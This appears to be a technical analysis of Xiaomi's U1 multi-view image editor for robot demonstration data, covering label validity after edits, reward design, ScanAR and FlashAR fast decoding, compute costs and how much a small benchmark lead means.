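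A remove instruction, such as "take away the binder clips", requires erasing the object and its shadow and filling the gap with whatever was behind it. That spot is often visible from another camera. If a wrist image shows a coffee stain just behind the clips, the stain should appear in the edited head image.

Moving an object combines a removal with an addition. In "move the cardboard box forward seven centimetres", the box must also remain the same box and travel a measured distance, and "forward" points in a different direction in each image. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) suggests how much can go wrong even with one camera. It used OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 to draw how a simulated robot's head view should look once a task is finished. The prompt tells the editor to keep the number of objects the same, to clear moved objects from their old places, and not to enlarge or beautify objects, move the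 camera or swap the robot's arms. For some tasks, the researchers added a silhouette that fixes the moved object's size and rotation, presumably because words were too imprecise.

Some inconsistencies between views should matter more than others. If the checks on the cloth are slightly larger in the head image than in a wrist image, both images still show the apple in the same place, but if the apple's position differs, the policy gets contradictory information about where to reach. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the value of another viewpoint and the value of keeping every visual factor consistent across viewpoints.

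### When the recorded action is still right

Over a whole demonstration, an edit E turns each triple (oₜ, sₜ, aₜ) into (E(oₜ), sₜ, aₜ). Let R(E(oₜ), sₜ, ℓ) be the set of actions that would be right in the edited scene, given the robot state and the task instruction ℓ. It is a set because there are usually several good ways to reach for an apple. The edit is safe if

aₜ ∈ R(E(oₜ), sₜ, ℓ) for every t

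The recorded movements are good labels for an edited scene if the robot, replaying them with that scene set up on a real table, would still complete the task without hitting anything.

| Edit to the fruit recording | Is the recorded action still right? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth or coloured lamp | Yes | The fruit and bag stay where they were |
| Stapler added in a far corner | Yes | Neither arm goes there |
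| Mug added between apple and bag | No | The arm would hit it |
| Pear added in a far corner | No | The robot would stop with fruit still on the table |
| Red apple turned green | Yes | Its shape and place are the same |
| Apple replaced with a plum | Probably not | The gripper might not close far enough |
| Apple moved five centimetres | No | The gripper would miss |

The pear is well away from the arms, but the instruction is to put the fruit in the bag, so the right action at the end of the recording would be to reach for the pear. The same pear would be harmless in a recording of someone shelving books, so whether an object is safe to add depends on the task as well as on the arm's path.

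The arm's path is hard to judge from one moment in a run. A mug that looks clear of the arm at two seconds may be in its way ten seconds later. An engineer could use the recorded robot states to mark everywhere on the table that either hand crosses, then reject edits that put an object there. The marked area would need a generous margin, because the states don't determine where the elbows are and a carried object sticks out beyond the gripper. The engineer would also have to check where the object ended up, since an instruction in ordinary language doesn't give U1 exact coordinates.

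Even a tablecloth edit can fail if it accidentally changes something else. 辛 gives the example of a new background that shifts the robot arm's pose, making the images useless for training. The margin for error is small. Suppose a gripper opens two centimetres wider than the apple, leaving one centimetre on either side. In a 512 by 512 image from a head camera one metre away, with a 60-degree field of view, one visual token covers about 3.6 centimetres of table, so redrawing the apple one token to the side would make the recorded grasp miss. In a wrist image taken from 20 centimetres away, the same one-token shift would be only about 0.7 centimetres.

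An edit can leave the recorded action correct and still be useless for training. If the new lamp is so dim that the apple can't be seen, the policy can't learn the action from the images.

### How U0 redrew scenes from depth

U0 could edit ordinary pictures using one to three reference images and a written request. For robot scenes, it used another method, which *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* calls embodied transfer. A program called Video Depth Anything turned the recorded images into depth maps, in which nearer surfaces are brighter. A user or another model rewrote one or more parts of the scene's five-part description, and U0 generated new colour images that fitted both the depth maps and the revised description.

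This makes it easy to produce many variations of a scene. For recordings of four tasks, including folding a towel and packing a phone, Xiaomi's researchers had Qwen3-VL write 1,000 alternatives for each part of the description except the task objects, then combined them at random. The workspace, lighting and background alone allow a billion combinations.

Because the depth maps supply the shapes separately from the colours, U0 can change the tablecloth without moving the apple. To test this, the researchers compared U0 with GPT-Image-2.0 on 300 sets of depth maps, half with a description close to the original scene and half with one that required a lot of new content. They then estimated depth from the generated images and compared it with depth estimated from the recorded images.

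| Agreement with the recorded images | U0, easy | U0, hard | GPT-Image-2.0, easy | GPT-Image-2.0, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with depth within a factor of 1.25 | 80% | 78% | 53% | 53% |
| Overlap of object regions (1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

U0 followed the depth maps much more closely than the OpenAI model did, and almost as well for hard descriptions as for easy ones. But the depth was off by more than a factor of 1.25 at about a fifth of its pixels, which at one metre means an error of at least 20 centimetres. Some of that error probably comes from the program that estimates depth. The average also gives a distant wall the same weight as the apple. A better test of label validity would measure the depth error in centimetres for only the arms and the objects they handle.

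Depth maps also leave out information that some tasks need. A row of books on a shelf is nearly a flat surface, so a depth map may barely show where one book ends and the next begins. The label on a condiment bottle doesn't appear in a depth map, so U0 would have to generate one from the description. U1 works from the colour images, which show the labels and book spines, so it can copy them.

Working from colour images also suits edits that change shapes. In U0's method, a stapler leaves a stapler-shaped bump in the depth maps. Deleting "stapler" from the description doesn't remove the bump, so U0 still has to paint something there. Removing the bump would mean flattening that part of the table in all three depth maps.

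A colour image combines shape and appearance without marking which parts must stay. U1 could therefore keep too much of the original, such as a patch of white cloth visible between two apples, or too little, shifting the edge of the gripper while repainting the cloth behind it. It has to learn from training which changes an instruction requires.

### Rewarding a finished edit

Predicting tokens is an indirect way to learn this. The usual training penalty gives equal weight to all 3,072 visual tokens in three 512 by 512 views. If 15 of those tokens contain the edges of the grippers, they get only about 0.5% of the weight, even though a mistake there could spoil the label. During this training, the network also always continues from correct earlier tokens, so it never practices continuing from its own mistakes.

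Reinforcement learning instead scores complete images that the model has generated. According to 凤凰网科技, Xiaomi used it to make the model better at following the instruction, preserving the original content and keeping the views consistent. The article doesn't specify the algorithm, the scorer or the weight given to each aim. The scores it reports are for the finished model, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning improved the results.

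Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate how such training can work on single images. In *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, they trained an existing image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to make only the requested change. They note that a request to add glasses to a portrait often slightly alters the person's hair and skin, and that removing a sign can shift the lighting of a whole scene.

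For each picture and instruction, the editor generates a group of candidates. A vision-language model compares each candidate with the original and lists missing changes and unrequested ones. A language model merges these lists into one checklist for each kind of failure, so that different wordings of the same flaw count once. The vision-language model then checks each candidate against both checklists. Chen and colleagues chose this over a single score because such scores are noisy and don't show whether the editor did too little or too much.

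Each candidate i ends up with two rewards, one for each kind of failure. An algorithm called GDPO compares each reward with the rest of the group before adding them up:

Aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = (rᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − μ⁽ᵏ⁾) / σ⁽ᵏ⁾

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ Aᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

rᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the candidate's reward of kind k, μ⁽ᵏ⁾ and σ⁽ᵏ⁾ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward, and wₖ is its weight. Without this step, a reward that varies more would dominate the sum. GDPO rescales the sums again across the whole batch, and training then makes candidates with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. For an autoregressive model such as U1, the simplest version adjusts the parameters to increase the sum of Aᵢ log P(Yᵢ | C) over the candidates, where P(Yᵢ | C) is the probability of generating the complete edit Yᵢ.

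This example uses invented counts for four attempts at replacing the white cloth in three camera views. Each reward is the negative of the number of failures, and the two weights are equal.

| Candidate | Missing changes | Unwanted changes | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth replaced everywhere, fruit and gripper altered | 0 | 5 | −0.79 |
| Cloth still white in one wrist view | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Cloth replaced everywhere, two small side effects | 0 | 2 | 0.82 |
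| Original images returned untouched | 3 | 0 | −0.56 |

The unedited images have the best possible score for preservation and would also score perfectly on multi-view consistency, since they are photographs of one real table. Two of Xiaomi's three aims therefore reward a model for leaving the images unchanged, so the reward for following the instruction has to be strong enough to outweigh them.

Chen and colleagues report that their training raised the editor's average on EditScore, an automatic rating of edits, from 5.21 to 5.88 across four benchmarks. On 600 examples, it reduced pixel changes outside the target area by 8.4%, a modest gain for a method designed to prevent them. Their most useful comparison kept the algorithm the same and changed the rewards. When they used EditScore's own ratings for prompt following and consistency as rewards, the average was only 3.78, well below the original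 5.21. Reinforcement learning with the wrong scorer can evidently make an editor worse, even when the same scorer is used to measure the results.

Consistency between views is probably the hardest part of U1's output to score. In July, Xiaomi's researchers had people compare U0's scenes because they considered no automatic measure reliable for this. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every candidate in every group, which is far too many for people to provide, so U1's training very likely relied on an automatic judge. That judge would have to compare all three images, because it could not detect that a mug was missing from one view by checking each image separately. Counting all flaws equally would also suit robot data poorly, because an altered lampshade and a displaced apple would each count as one unwanted change, but only the displaced apple makes the recorded action wrong.

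### Editing a whole recording

A 20-second run of fruit bagging at 30 frames a second has 600 moments, which take up about 1.8 million visual tokens as 512 by 512 images. Emu3.5's limit of 32,768 tokens has room for five of those moments with their edits, or a sixth of a second, so U1 can't edit the whole run at once. Goodtech says U1 retouches the video streams of all three cameras, but doesn't explain what links one edited moment to the next.

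If the engineer repeats the same instruction 600 times, each run may produce a slightly different checked cloth, because U1 samples its tokens at random. The edited recording would then flicker when played back. This may not matter for a policy that acts only on the current images, because its training treats every moment as a separate example and the recorded action is right with any of the cloths. The extra variety might even help. A policy that compares several recent frames to judge motion would have more trouble, because the cloth's pattern could change thirty times a second, unlike a real tablecloth's.

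Adding objects creates a different problem, because an object may land in the arm's path. If each placement has a 1% chance of blocking the arm, editing a recording's 600 moments separately would produce about six bad moments per recording. If the engineer could choose one placement and use it throughout a recording, about one recording in a hundred would have the object in the way. The overall share of bad examples would be about the same, but a person can spot a bad recording by looking at a few frames, whereas six bad moments among 600 are easy to miss.

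The camera views in an edited recording could agree with each other at every moment and still flicker over time. *TriWorldBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement between three camera views separately from agreement over time. The benchmark uses 500 episodes from 50 two-armed tasks and 19 metrics to test models that predict what a robot's head and wrist cameras will see.

One possible remedy is to give the model an edited moment as a reference for the next one. The three current images, three edited reference images and three new images would take 9,216 tokens, well within Emu3.5's limit, though U1 would need training on examples in that format. U0's method partly solved the problem by using Video Depth Anything, whose depth maps are consistent from frame to frame. This keeps shapes steady, but a phrase like "a checked cloth" still doesn't specify the exact pattern.

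Video generators can produce a whole clip at once, but according to *Augmentron* (2026), they need more computation for longer recordings and additional cameras, and keeping the views consistent remains difficult. Augmentron creates the new surroundings once instead of generating every frame, then uses the camera calibration and robot state to calculate where they belong in each fixed and wrist view. The same checked cloth can therefore appear in all 1,800 images of the fruit recording. Augmentron also uses the robot's geometry and notes about the task to mark the regions that must not change, and combines the original recording with the new surroundings.

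This protects the arms and the fruit more directly than U1's approach, which regenerates every token of the picture. But copying is likely to work less well for lighting edits, because an apple copied from the original recording would still look lit by the old white lamp, even on a table that is now purple. U1 can repaint the apple in the new light but may change its outline.

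## Generating images row by row to save time

With raster decoding, U1 would generate the thousands of tokens in each edit one at a time, left to right and top to bottom. ScanAR, a method that Xiaomi's robotics researchers published in November 2026, generates most rows each in one step. It cuts the time U1 takes to generate a 512 by 512 image from 57.17 to 4.37 seconds on an H20, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to Goodtech.

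### Why one token at a time is slow

Each new token takes one forward pass, a run through all 64 layers of the network. Each pass needs the previous token as part of its input, so the passes must run one after another, even on a GPU with more processors. A 512 by 512 image takes 1,055 passes.

Each pass also moves a lot of data for very little arithmetic. To compute one token, the GPU has to read almost all the parameters from its memory, about 65 gigabytes. *FlashAR* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes raster decoding as limited by memory bandwidth for this reason. Qu and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per pass for Emu3.5 on an H20. The chip can read at least four terabytes a second, so reading the parameters should take no more than about 16 milliseconds. Most of the rest is probably overhead from starting many small operations. Reading the parameters and starting the operations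 take nearly the same time for 32 tokens as for one, so handling more tokens in each pass saves time overall.

### How ScanAR fills the grid

The network's last layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers for each token, called its hidden state. In raster decoding, the output table turns this list into probabilities for the next token to the right. In ScanAR, it gives probabilities for the token below, except in the first row. For a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, the method works like this:

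1. The network generates the first row as usual, one token at a time. This takes 32 passes.
2. It processes the finished first row once more, now letting every token use information from the whole row. This takes one pass and produces no new tokens.
3. It draws all 32 tokens of the second row at once, each from the hidden state of the token directly above. It then processes the new row as a whole, which gives the hidden states for the third row, and so on to the bottom. This takes 31 passes.

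The total is 32 + 1 + 31 = 64 passes. Raster decoding takes 1,024, or 1,055 if the end-of-row markers are counted.

The extra pass in step 2 is necessary because each token in the first row draws only on the tokens to its left. The leftmost token carries no information about the rest of its row, so it would be a poor basis for predicting the patch below it. Later rows don't need an extra pass because the network already processes each of them whole.

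For a grid of H rows and W columns, both counted from zero, the network draws the token in row i and column j at step

s(i, j) = j, if i = 0

s(i, j) = W + i − 1, if i > 0

Counting from 0, the token in row 10, column 20 of the 32 by 32 grid comes at step 340 in raster decoding. In ScanAR, it comes at step 41, along with the rest of its row. The last row comes at step 62, so there are 63 drawing steps, plus the extra pass. ScanAR therefore needs H + W passes instead of H × W. For square images, this cuts the number of passes by a factor of 8 at 256 by 256 pixels, 16 at 512 by 512 and 32 at 1,024 by 1,024.

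Although each prediction starts from the token above, it can use much more than that token. The hidden state also contains information from the instruction, the original images and all the finished rows. An attention rule sets which positions k the token at position q can use:

V(q) = {k : k ≤ q}, for text and the first row

V(q) = {k : k < bᵢ} ∪ Rᵢ, for row i > 0

Rᵢ is the set of positions in row i, and bᵢ is the first of them. A token in a later row can use everything before its row and all of its own row, including the tokens to its right. This doesn't reveal the tokens being predicted, because the model uses the states from row i only to predict row i + 1.

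### Training a model to scan

Emu3.5 learned to predict the token to the right, so it needs further training before it can predict the token below. The penalty for an image is the average over all its tokens:

L_vis = −(1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(yᵢⱼ | gᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the correct token and gᵢⱼ is the hidden state used to predict it. In the first row, that is the state of the token to the left (for the very first token, of whatever precedes the image). In all other rows, it is the state of the token above. The full training objective adds two more terms:

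L = L_vis + λ_txt L_txt + λ_d T² KL(P_raster ‖ P_scan)

L_txt is the ordinary penalty for text. KL measures how far ScanAR's probabilities are from those of a frozen copy of the raster model. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. For U0, Xiaomi's researchers set T to 2 and reduced the weight λ_d from 0.3 to zero over the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps.

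Training with ScanAR is only slightly slower than ordinary training. With sequences of about 8,000 tokens, a step took 21.3 seconds instead of 20.2. All the correct tokens are available at once during training, so the GPU can compute every row's penalty in one pass. A temporary copy of the first row serves the same purpose as step 2.

An older method, ZipAR, shows why the training is needed. It uses the raster model unchanged and starts each row once the row above is a few tokens ahead. Qu and colleagues tested it on a small image generator with a 16 by 16 grid, using FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). ZipAR scored 5.69 with 144 passes, close to the 5.59 that ScanAR reached with 32 passes. With 60 passes, ZipAR's score worsened to 55.96 because the model had to predict tokens without the left-hand context it always had in training.

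### Drawing a row without coordination

ScanAR is faster because it ignores a dependence that raster decoding keeps. Given the rows above and the context C, it treats the tokens in a row as independent:

P(row i | rows above, C) ≈ ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | rows above, C)

Each token loses only the context to its left in the same row, which is at most 31 tokens. The model can still use all the rows above, which fix most of the layout.

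Suppose U1 is adding a mug whose rim is four patches wide and could equally well start in this row or the next. In raster decoding, the first patch determines where the rim starts, and the other three match it. If ScanAR gave each patch an independent 50% chance of starting the rim in this row, all four would agree only one time in eight, and otherwise the rim would be ragged. Real probabilities are rarely this even, because the instruction and the rows above usually favour one option. Qu and colleagues say the approximation may matter more for content with fine detail that depends on its neighbours along a row.

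When U1 copies part of the original image, such as an apple, it should give most of the probability for each patch to one token, so drawing the tokens separately produces the same apple. Edits should therefore lose less quality than scenes generated from a description, with most of the loss in new objects and patterns. Goodtech reports a small drop of 0.28 points in U1's edit score.

The layout of the three views also affects speed and consistency. If U1 generates three separate 32 by 32 grids, an edit takes 3 × 64 = 192 passes, and U1 can refer to the finished head view when generating a wrist view. Placed side by side on one canvas, the views form a grid of 32 rows and 96 columns, which takes 96 + 32 = 128 passes. But ScanAR then draws most rows in all three views at the same time, so the mug could start out blue in one view and red in another.

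### U0's diagonals

BAAI had already built a fast mode for Emu3.5, called Discrete Diffusion Adaptation. It predicts an image's tokens in parallel and makes generation about 20 times as fast, according to *Emu3.5*. The adaptation required training on a few billion tokens. Zhou and colleagues object that a diffusion objective changes what the model originally learned to do and often harms fine structure.

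For U0, Xiaomi instead adapted Zhou and colleagues' FlashAR method. FlashAR generates an image one diagonal at a time, with each diagonal running from lower left to upper right. Tokens on the same diagonal have the same value of i + j, and the GPU finishes the tokens to the left of and above each token before reaching it. A 32 by 32 grid has 63 diagonals, so FlashAR needs about as many steps as ScanAR.

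FlashAR uses both neighbours. The model's original prediction head works from the left neighbour, and a new vertical head works from the one above. A small network then mixes their scores:

z = g · z_left + (1 − g) · z_above

The gate g is between 0 and 1 and varies from patch to patch. Zhou and colleagues found that the vertical head works better when it takes its input from a layer before the last, because the final layers are specialised for predicting the patch to the right. They therefore gave the vertical head its own copy of the top few layers. They trained only the new parts first, then the whole model.

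Five copied layers of about 0.49 billion parameters each, plus a second output table, would add about 3.9 billion parameters. This is close to the four-billion difference between Xiaomi's two parameter counts for U0.

Xiaomi's version, FlashAR+, also handles editing. It reads the instruction and reference images in the normal way and generates only the new image along diagonals. The researchers found they had to train the original head directly as well. Otherwise, the gate could come to rely on that head alone while the head was still poorly adapted, which made the pictures worse.

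*Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* gives the time for a 1,024 by 1,024 image on one H20:

| Method for U0 | Seconds per image | Speed relative to raster |
|---|---|---|
| Raster decoding | 450.77 | 1 |
| FlashAR+ | 16.56 | 27.2 times |
| FlashAR+ with batching | 5.44 | 82.9 times |

The last row uses vLLM, an open-source program that lets a GPU work on many requests together, here up to 28 sequences. Xiaomi Robotics labels the 5.44 seconds as the latency of a single sample, which is misleading because batching produces more images per hour but makes each one take longer to finish. U0 runs two sequences per image, one with the instruction and one without, and uses the difference to follow the instruction more closely. If both count towards the 28, the GPU works on 14 images at once and each takes about 76 seconds. Raster decoding would also gain from batching, so 27-fold is a fairer figure for the speedup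 from the diagonal method itself.

### The controlled test on Emu3.5

Qu and colleagues ran raster decoding and ScanAR on Emu3.5-Image with the same code, GPU and prompts. A 512 by 512 image took 64.60 seconds with raster decoding and 4.69 seconds with ScanAR, a 13.8-fold speedup. The speedup is smaller than the 16.5-fold drop in passes, from 1,055 to 64, because a pass that handles a whole row takes about 74 milliseconds instead of 61. The GPU has to compute 32 tokens in that pass instead of one.

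To adapt the model, the researchers trained it on about 80,000 text-image pairs, and this training alone could have changed its quality. To account for this, they also fine-tuned a raster version on the same pairs. That version averaged 82.01 out of 100 on GenEval over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.85, and ScanAR scored 82.36.

| GenEval category | Original raster model | Raster, same data | ScanAR | FlashAR |
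|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 80.48 | 82.01 | 82.36 | 80.29 |
| Two objects | 94.95 | 92.22 | 87.88 | 91.92 |
| Counting | 53.75 | 66.50 | 69.06 | 53.75 |
| Position | 73.00 | 77.95 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| Matching colours to objects | 70.25 | 67.30 | 68.00 | 64.00 |

Row-by-row decoding caused no measurable loss in quality, and the improvement over the original model came mainly from the data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the raster version trained for 2,000 steps and ScanAR for 20,000.

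ScanAR did worse at drawing two requested objects, scoring 4.3 points below the raster version with the same data. Two objects often stand side by side and share rows, so poor coordination within rows might do harm here. The researchers looked for this effect in the position category, where ScanAR got 84% of left-or-right requests correct but only 76% of above-or-below ones. Because left-or-right pairs are the ones that share rows, the researchers take this as evidence that same-row relations are not a weak point. The evidence would be more convincing with the same breakdown for the raster model, which may also do better on left-or-right requests.

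ScanAR was also faster than FlashAR, taking 4.69 seconds compared with 5.68, after fewer training steps on the same data. When each method served 64 requests together, ScanAR averaged 1.15 seconds per image and FlashAR averaged 1.37. ScanAR's peak memory was 110.7 gigabytes, 28 gigabytes less than FlashAR's.

Qu and colleagues also trained small image generators from scratch on ImageNet, a standard photo collection. At three of the four sizes, ScanAR's FID was within 0.13 of raster decoding's. At the largest size, 1.4 billion parameters, ScanAR was clearly worse, at 3.46 against 3.09. One result isn't enough to establish that the gap grows with size, and the much larger Emu3.5 showed no overall loss.

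### Robot scenes and video from U0

The test closest to U1's work has U0 redraw robot scenes from depth maps. Qu and colleagues gave 300 prompts to the original U0 and to a version adapted to ScanAR, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate the results out of 10. The original scored 7.52 overall and the ScanAR version 7.49. For consistency between views, they scored 7.5 and 7.6, so drawing rows without coordination did not noticeably reduce consistency in this test, even though U0 puts all its views on one canvas.

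Image quality fell from 8.05 to 7.76, and with 300 prompts, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. A slight blur may not matter on a tablecloth, but a policy needs sharp edges on the gripper and the object it is about to grasp. GPT-5.4 did not measure positions in centimetres, so the test can't rule out small shifts that would make an action label wrong.

In a second test, U0 wrote the steps of a task and generated the cameras' views after each step. ScanAR reduced the average time per image from 57.3 to 5.2 seconds, including the time to write the text. The generated views were slightly less similar to the starting scene (0.577 instead of 0.616, on a scale where 1 means identical). The written steps matched the correct ones 80.1% of the time, up from 53.6%. The researchers attribute this improvement to the extra training data. However, the 80 test cases came from the training portion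 of that data, so the model may have been trained on the answers.

The third test used 1,000 robot videos from WorldArena. Each frame was a grid of 28 by 37 tokens and took 65 passes to generate instead of 1,036.

| WorldArena measure | Raster U0 | U0 with ScanAR |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 69.32 | 68.44 |
| Dynamic degree (amount of motion) | 73.07 | 67.58 |
| Flow score (amount of motion) | 82.38 | 74.97 |
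| Instruction following | 80.20 | 83.12 |
| Interaction quality | 74.28 | 77.40 |

The videos made with ScanAR had less motion. That may not be a flaw, because a robot arm that drifts about also scores well on motion, and the ratings for carrying out the task went up. Qu and colleagues can't tell whether the decoding caused the change, because the ScanAR model had extra training on a narrow set of robot data and the two models used different sampling settings. To separate the causes, they would have to retrain the raster model on the same data, which they put off because of the cost. The finding matters little for U1, which makes still images.

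### Memory for 34 billion parameters

U1's 34 billion parameters take 68 gigabytes if they are stored in the same format as U0's, and the image tokenizer adds about one more if it is the same as Emu3.5's. The GPU also stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. With Emu3.5's layer sizes, this cache takes about a quarter of a megabyte per token. An edit with three 512 by 512 images in and three out has 6,144 visual tokens, so its cache takes about 1.6 gigabytes, or 3.2 if U1, like U0, runs a second sequence without the instruction.

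A single edit would therefore need at least 72 gigabytes, plus working space. That is a tight fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU but fits easily on an H20, which has 96 or 141 gigabytes. A user with smaller GPUs could split the model across two, as the Hugging Face page for the predecessor, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, describes for that model. ScanAR makes U1 faster, but it doesn't reduce the size of the weights, so it doesn't let U1 run on cheaper hardware.

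Adapting U1 to another robot's cameras takes far more memory. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, including the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, or 544 gigabytes for U1. Qu and colleagues adapted Emu3.5 using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes each.

### Editing one hour of demonstrations

At 30 frames a second, the hour of fruit bagging comes to 324,000 images. Assume that each is 512 by 512 pixels, that U1's 4.37 seconds per image includes reading the originals, and that nobody has to redo a failed edit. One edited copy of the hour then takes

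324,000 × 4.37 seconds ≈ 1.42 million seconds ≈ 393 GPU-hours

on an H20. That is 16 days on one GPU or about two days on eight. Raster decoding would take 5,145 GPU-hours, or seven months on one GPU.

Batching should reduce this time further. With 64 requests, ScanAR took 1.15 seconds per image to generate new images from text. When a GPU is fully occupied, the time depends mostly on the number of tokens it processes. An edit has as many tokens from the original image as new ones, so it should take about twice as long, or roughly 2.3 seconds.

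An engineer can also edit fewer frames, since neighbouring frames at 30 a second are nearly identical.

| Frames edited per second | Images per hour of recording | Raster, GPU-hours | ScanAR, GPU-hours | ScanAR with batching, GPU-hours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 324,000 | 5,145 | 393 | 207 |
| 10 | 108,000 | 1,715 | 131 | 69 |
| 1 | 10,800 | 172 | 13 | 7 |

One frame a second may be too few for training. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, the policy in U0's robot trials received new images only once a second, but those images could show the hand at any point on its way to the apple. Training on ten frames a second would cover many more of these positions.

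At an assumed rent of two dollars per GPU-hour, an edited copy of an hour's recording at ten frames a second costs about $260 without batching and $140 with it. That could easily exceed an operator's hourly wage, so U1 isn't obviously cheaper than recording another hour in one new setting, but it makes variety easier to add. If each run of fruit bagging lasts 20 seconds, the hour contains 180 runs. U1 can give each run a different cloth, lamp and set of clutter for the same GPU time, while an operator would have to stop and rearrange the table 180 times.

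Xiaomi's U1 tests used at most eight hours of demonstrations per task. Making one edited copy of eight hours, at ten frames a second and without batching, would take about 1,050 GPU-hours, or five and a half days on eight H20s. For U0's trials, Xiaomi edited about 40 hours per task. At the same frame rate and 5.44 seconds for a canvas with all three views, that would take about 2,200 GPU-hours per task.

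## How well the edits score against general image editors

A robotics company that wants edited recordings could also use a general image editor, such as Google's Nano Banana 2.1 or OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. Xiaomi compared U1 with these two and seven other recent editors, some open and some closed. The test had 336 cases, each with three camera views, and covered all five operations. Xiaomi built the test from open robot datasets, according to 杨.

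An AI model rated the results out of 10. Le Fil Robotique, a French news site, summarized Xiaomi's paper in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U1* (2026) and identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An AI system wrote that summary and nobody read it before publication, so the model's identity is less certain than the scores, which 凤凰网科技 also reports.

| Rating out of 10 | U1 | Nano Banana 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
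| Following instructions | 6.75 | Below 6.75 |
| Multi-view consistency | 6.54 | Below 6.54 |
| Overall | 6.56 | 6.52 |

U1 came first on all three lines, and Nano Banana 2.1 was second overall.

### What goes into the overall score

The plain average of 6.75 and 6.54 is about 6.65, so another rating probably pulls the overall score down to 6.56. If there is one more and all three count equally, U1's score on it was

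3 × 6.56 − 6.75 − 6.54 = 6.39

which would be its lowest. The third rating could be for preserving the original content, one of Xiaomi's aims in reinforcement learning, or for image quality. Poor preservation would be worse for robot data, because it can make the recorded actions wrong.

U1 may not have come first on this rating. 杨 lists the three scores in the table as the ones U1 won and mentions no others. With the three ratings weighted equally, U1's overall lead of 0.04 over Nano Banana 2.1 equals a lead of 0.12 points when the ratings are added together. If U1 led by more than that on instructions and consistency combined, Nano Banana 2.1 scored higher on the third rating.

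Xiaomi may also have used a formula that needs no third rating, such as multiplying the two ratings for each case and taking the square root. An edit rated 9 for instructions and 4 for consistency would then score 6 instead of the simple average of 6.5.

Very different editors could average near 6.5. One might make small mistakes in every case, while another might get two thirds of the cases right and ruin the rest. The second would be far more useful for producing training data, provided an engineer could find and discard the ruined ones.

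Neither 凤凰网科技 nor Goodtech gives separate results for each operation. An editor could be good at changing tablecloths, lighting and clutter, which is what Xiaomi's robot training data needed, and still have a mediocre average because it can't move a box accurately. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* reports that U0's scores on ordinary single pictures varied by type of edit, averaging 4.72 out of 5 for changing the style, 4.21 for adding an object and 3.28 for extracting one.

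How the other editors received the three views also affects what their consistency scores mean, but 凤凰网科技 doesn't specify this. If Xiaomi sent each view in a separate request, an editor couldn't match the mug in one picture to the mug it had drawn in the previous one. The comparison was much fairer if all three views went in together.

U1's training data may also have given it an advantage. U0 was trained partly on open robot datasets, including AgiBotWorld-Beta and Open X-Embodiment, and the depth maps in its editing test came from the same domain as its training data. If U1's 336 test cases also resemble its training data, U1 had trained on many examples of similar arms and camera positions, and a general editor probably hadn't. That would benefit a customer with the same kind of robot, but U1 might not rank first on edits for an unusual robot.

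### How much a lead of 0.04 points means

Across the 336 cases, U1's lead over Nano Banana 2.1 totals about 13 points. Nano Banana 2.1 would have come first if it had scored 7 instead of 0 on two of its failed edits.

Whether a lead could be due to chance depends on how much the gap between the two models varies from case to case. If σ is the standard deviation of that gap and n is the number of cases, the standard error of the average lead is

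SE = σ / √n

Suppose σ is 2 points, which is plausible if one model often succeeds at an edit that the other gets wrong. The standard error is then 2 / √336, or about 0.11, and the 95% range for U1's true lead runs from −0.17 to 0.25. A lead of 0.04 would be distinguishable from chance only if σ were below about 0.37, which would require the two models to score nearly the same on almost every case. With σ at 2, Xiaomi would have needed roughly 9,600 cases to detect a lead that small.

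U1 and Nano Banana 2.1 were therefore too close overall to rank on this test. That is still a good result for a model that anyone can download and adapt to their own robot's cameras. U1 may have a clearer advantage in following instructions or in consistency, but judging that requires the other editors' scores on those ratings.

A breakdown by operation would be even less precise. Each operation has about 67 cases on average, so with the same σ, the margin of error for a lead on a single operation is almost half a point.

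### The score of the fast version

ScanAR makes U1 about 13 times as fast, so anyone editing hours of recordings would want it. Goodtech reports that ScanAR lowers "the editing score" by 0.28 points, but doesn't specify which score that is.

If it is the overall score, the fast version gets 6.28, which would put it 0.24 points behind Nano Banana 2.1. That gap would be six times the slow version's lead. It would probably be real, since it is a little over twice the standard error calculated above.

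The loss might instead apply to just one of three equally weighted ratings, which would lower the overall score by 0.09, to 6.47. That is still below Nano Banana 2.1's 6.52, though the difference is too small to mean much. On either reading, U1 ranks first only with raster decoding, which is too slow for hours of recordings. Goodtech's figure could also come from a different test, in which case it can't be subtracted from 6.56.

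A loss of 0.28 is larger than I would expect from U0's results. ScanAR lowered the AI judge's overall rating of U0's robot scenes by only 0.03 out of 10, and Qu and colleagues concluded that it preserves their overall quality. The tests had different tasks and apparently different judges, so the two losses aren't directly comparable. Still, U1 should have lost less than U0, since most of an edited picture is copied from the original. U1 may have lost more because the judge bases its score mainly on the new objects and patterns, where ScanAR is most likely to make mistakes.

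### Can an AI model judge three views?

In July, Xiaomi's researchers had people compare U0's generated scenes because they didn't trust any automatic measure to do it. Five months later, Xiaomi had an AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, rate multi-view consistency for U1. Gemini 4 Argon may be better at this than the tools Xiaomi had in July. Xiaomi could test this by having people rate some of the same edits and seeing how often they agree with the model, but 凤凰网科技 and Goodtech report no such check.

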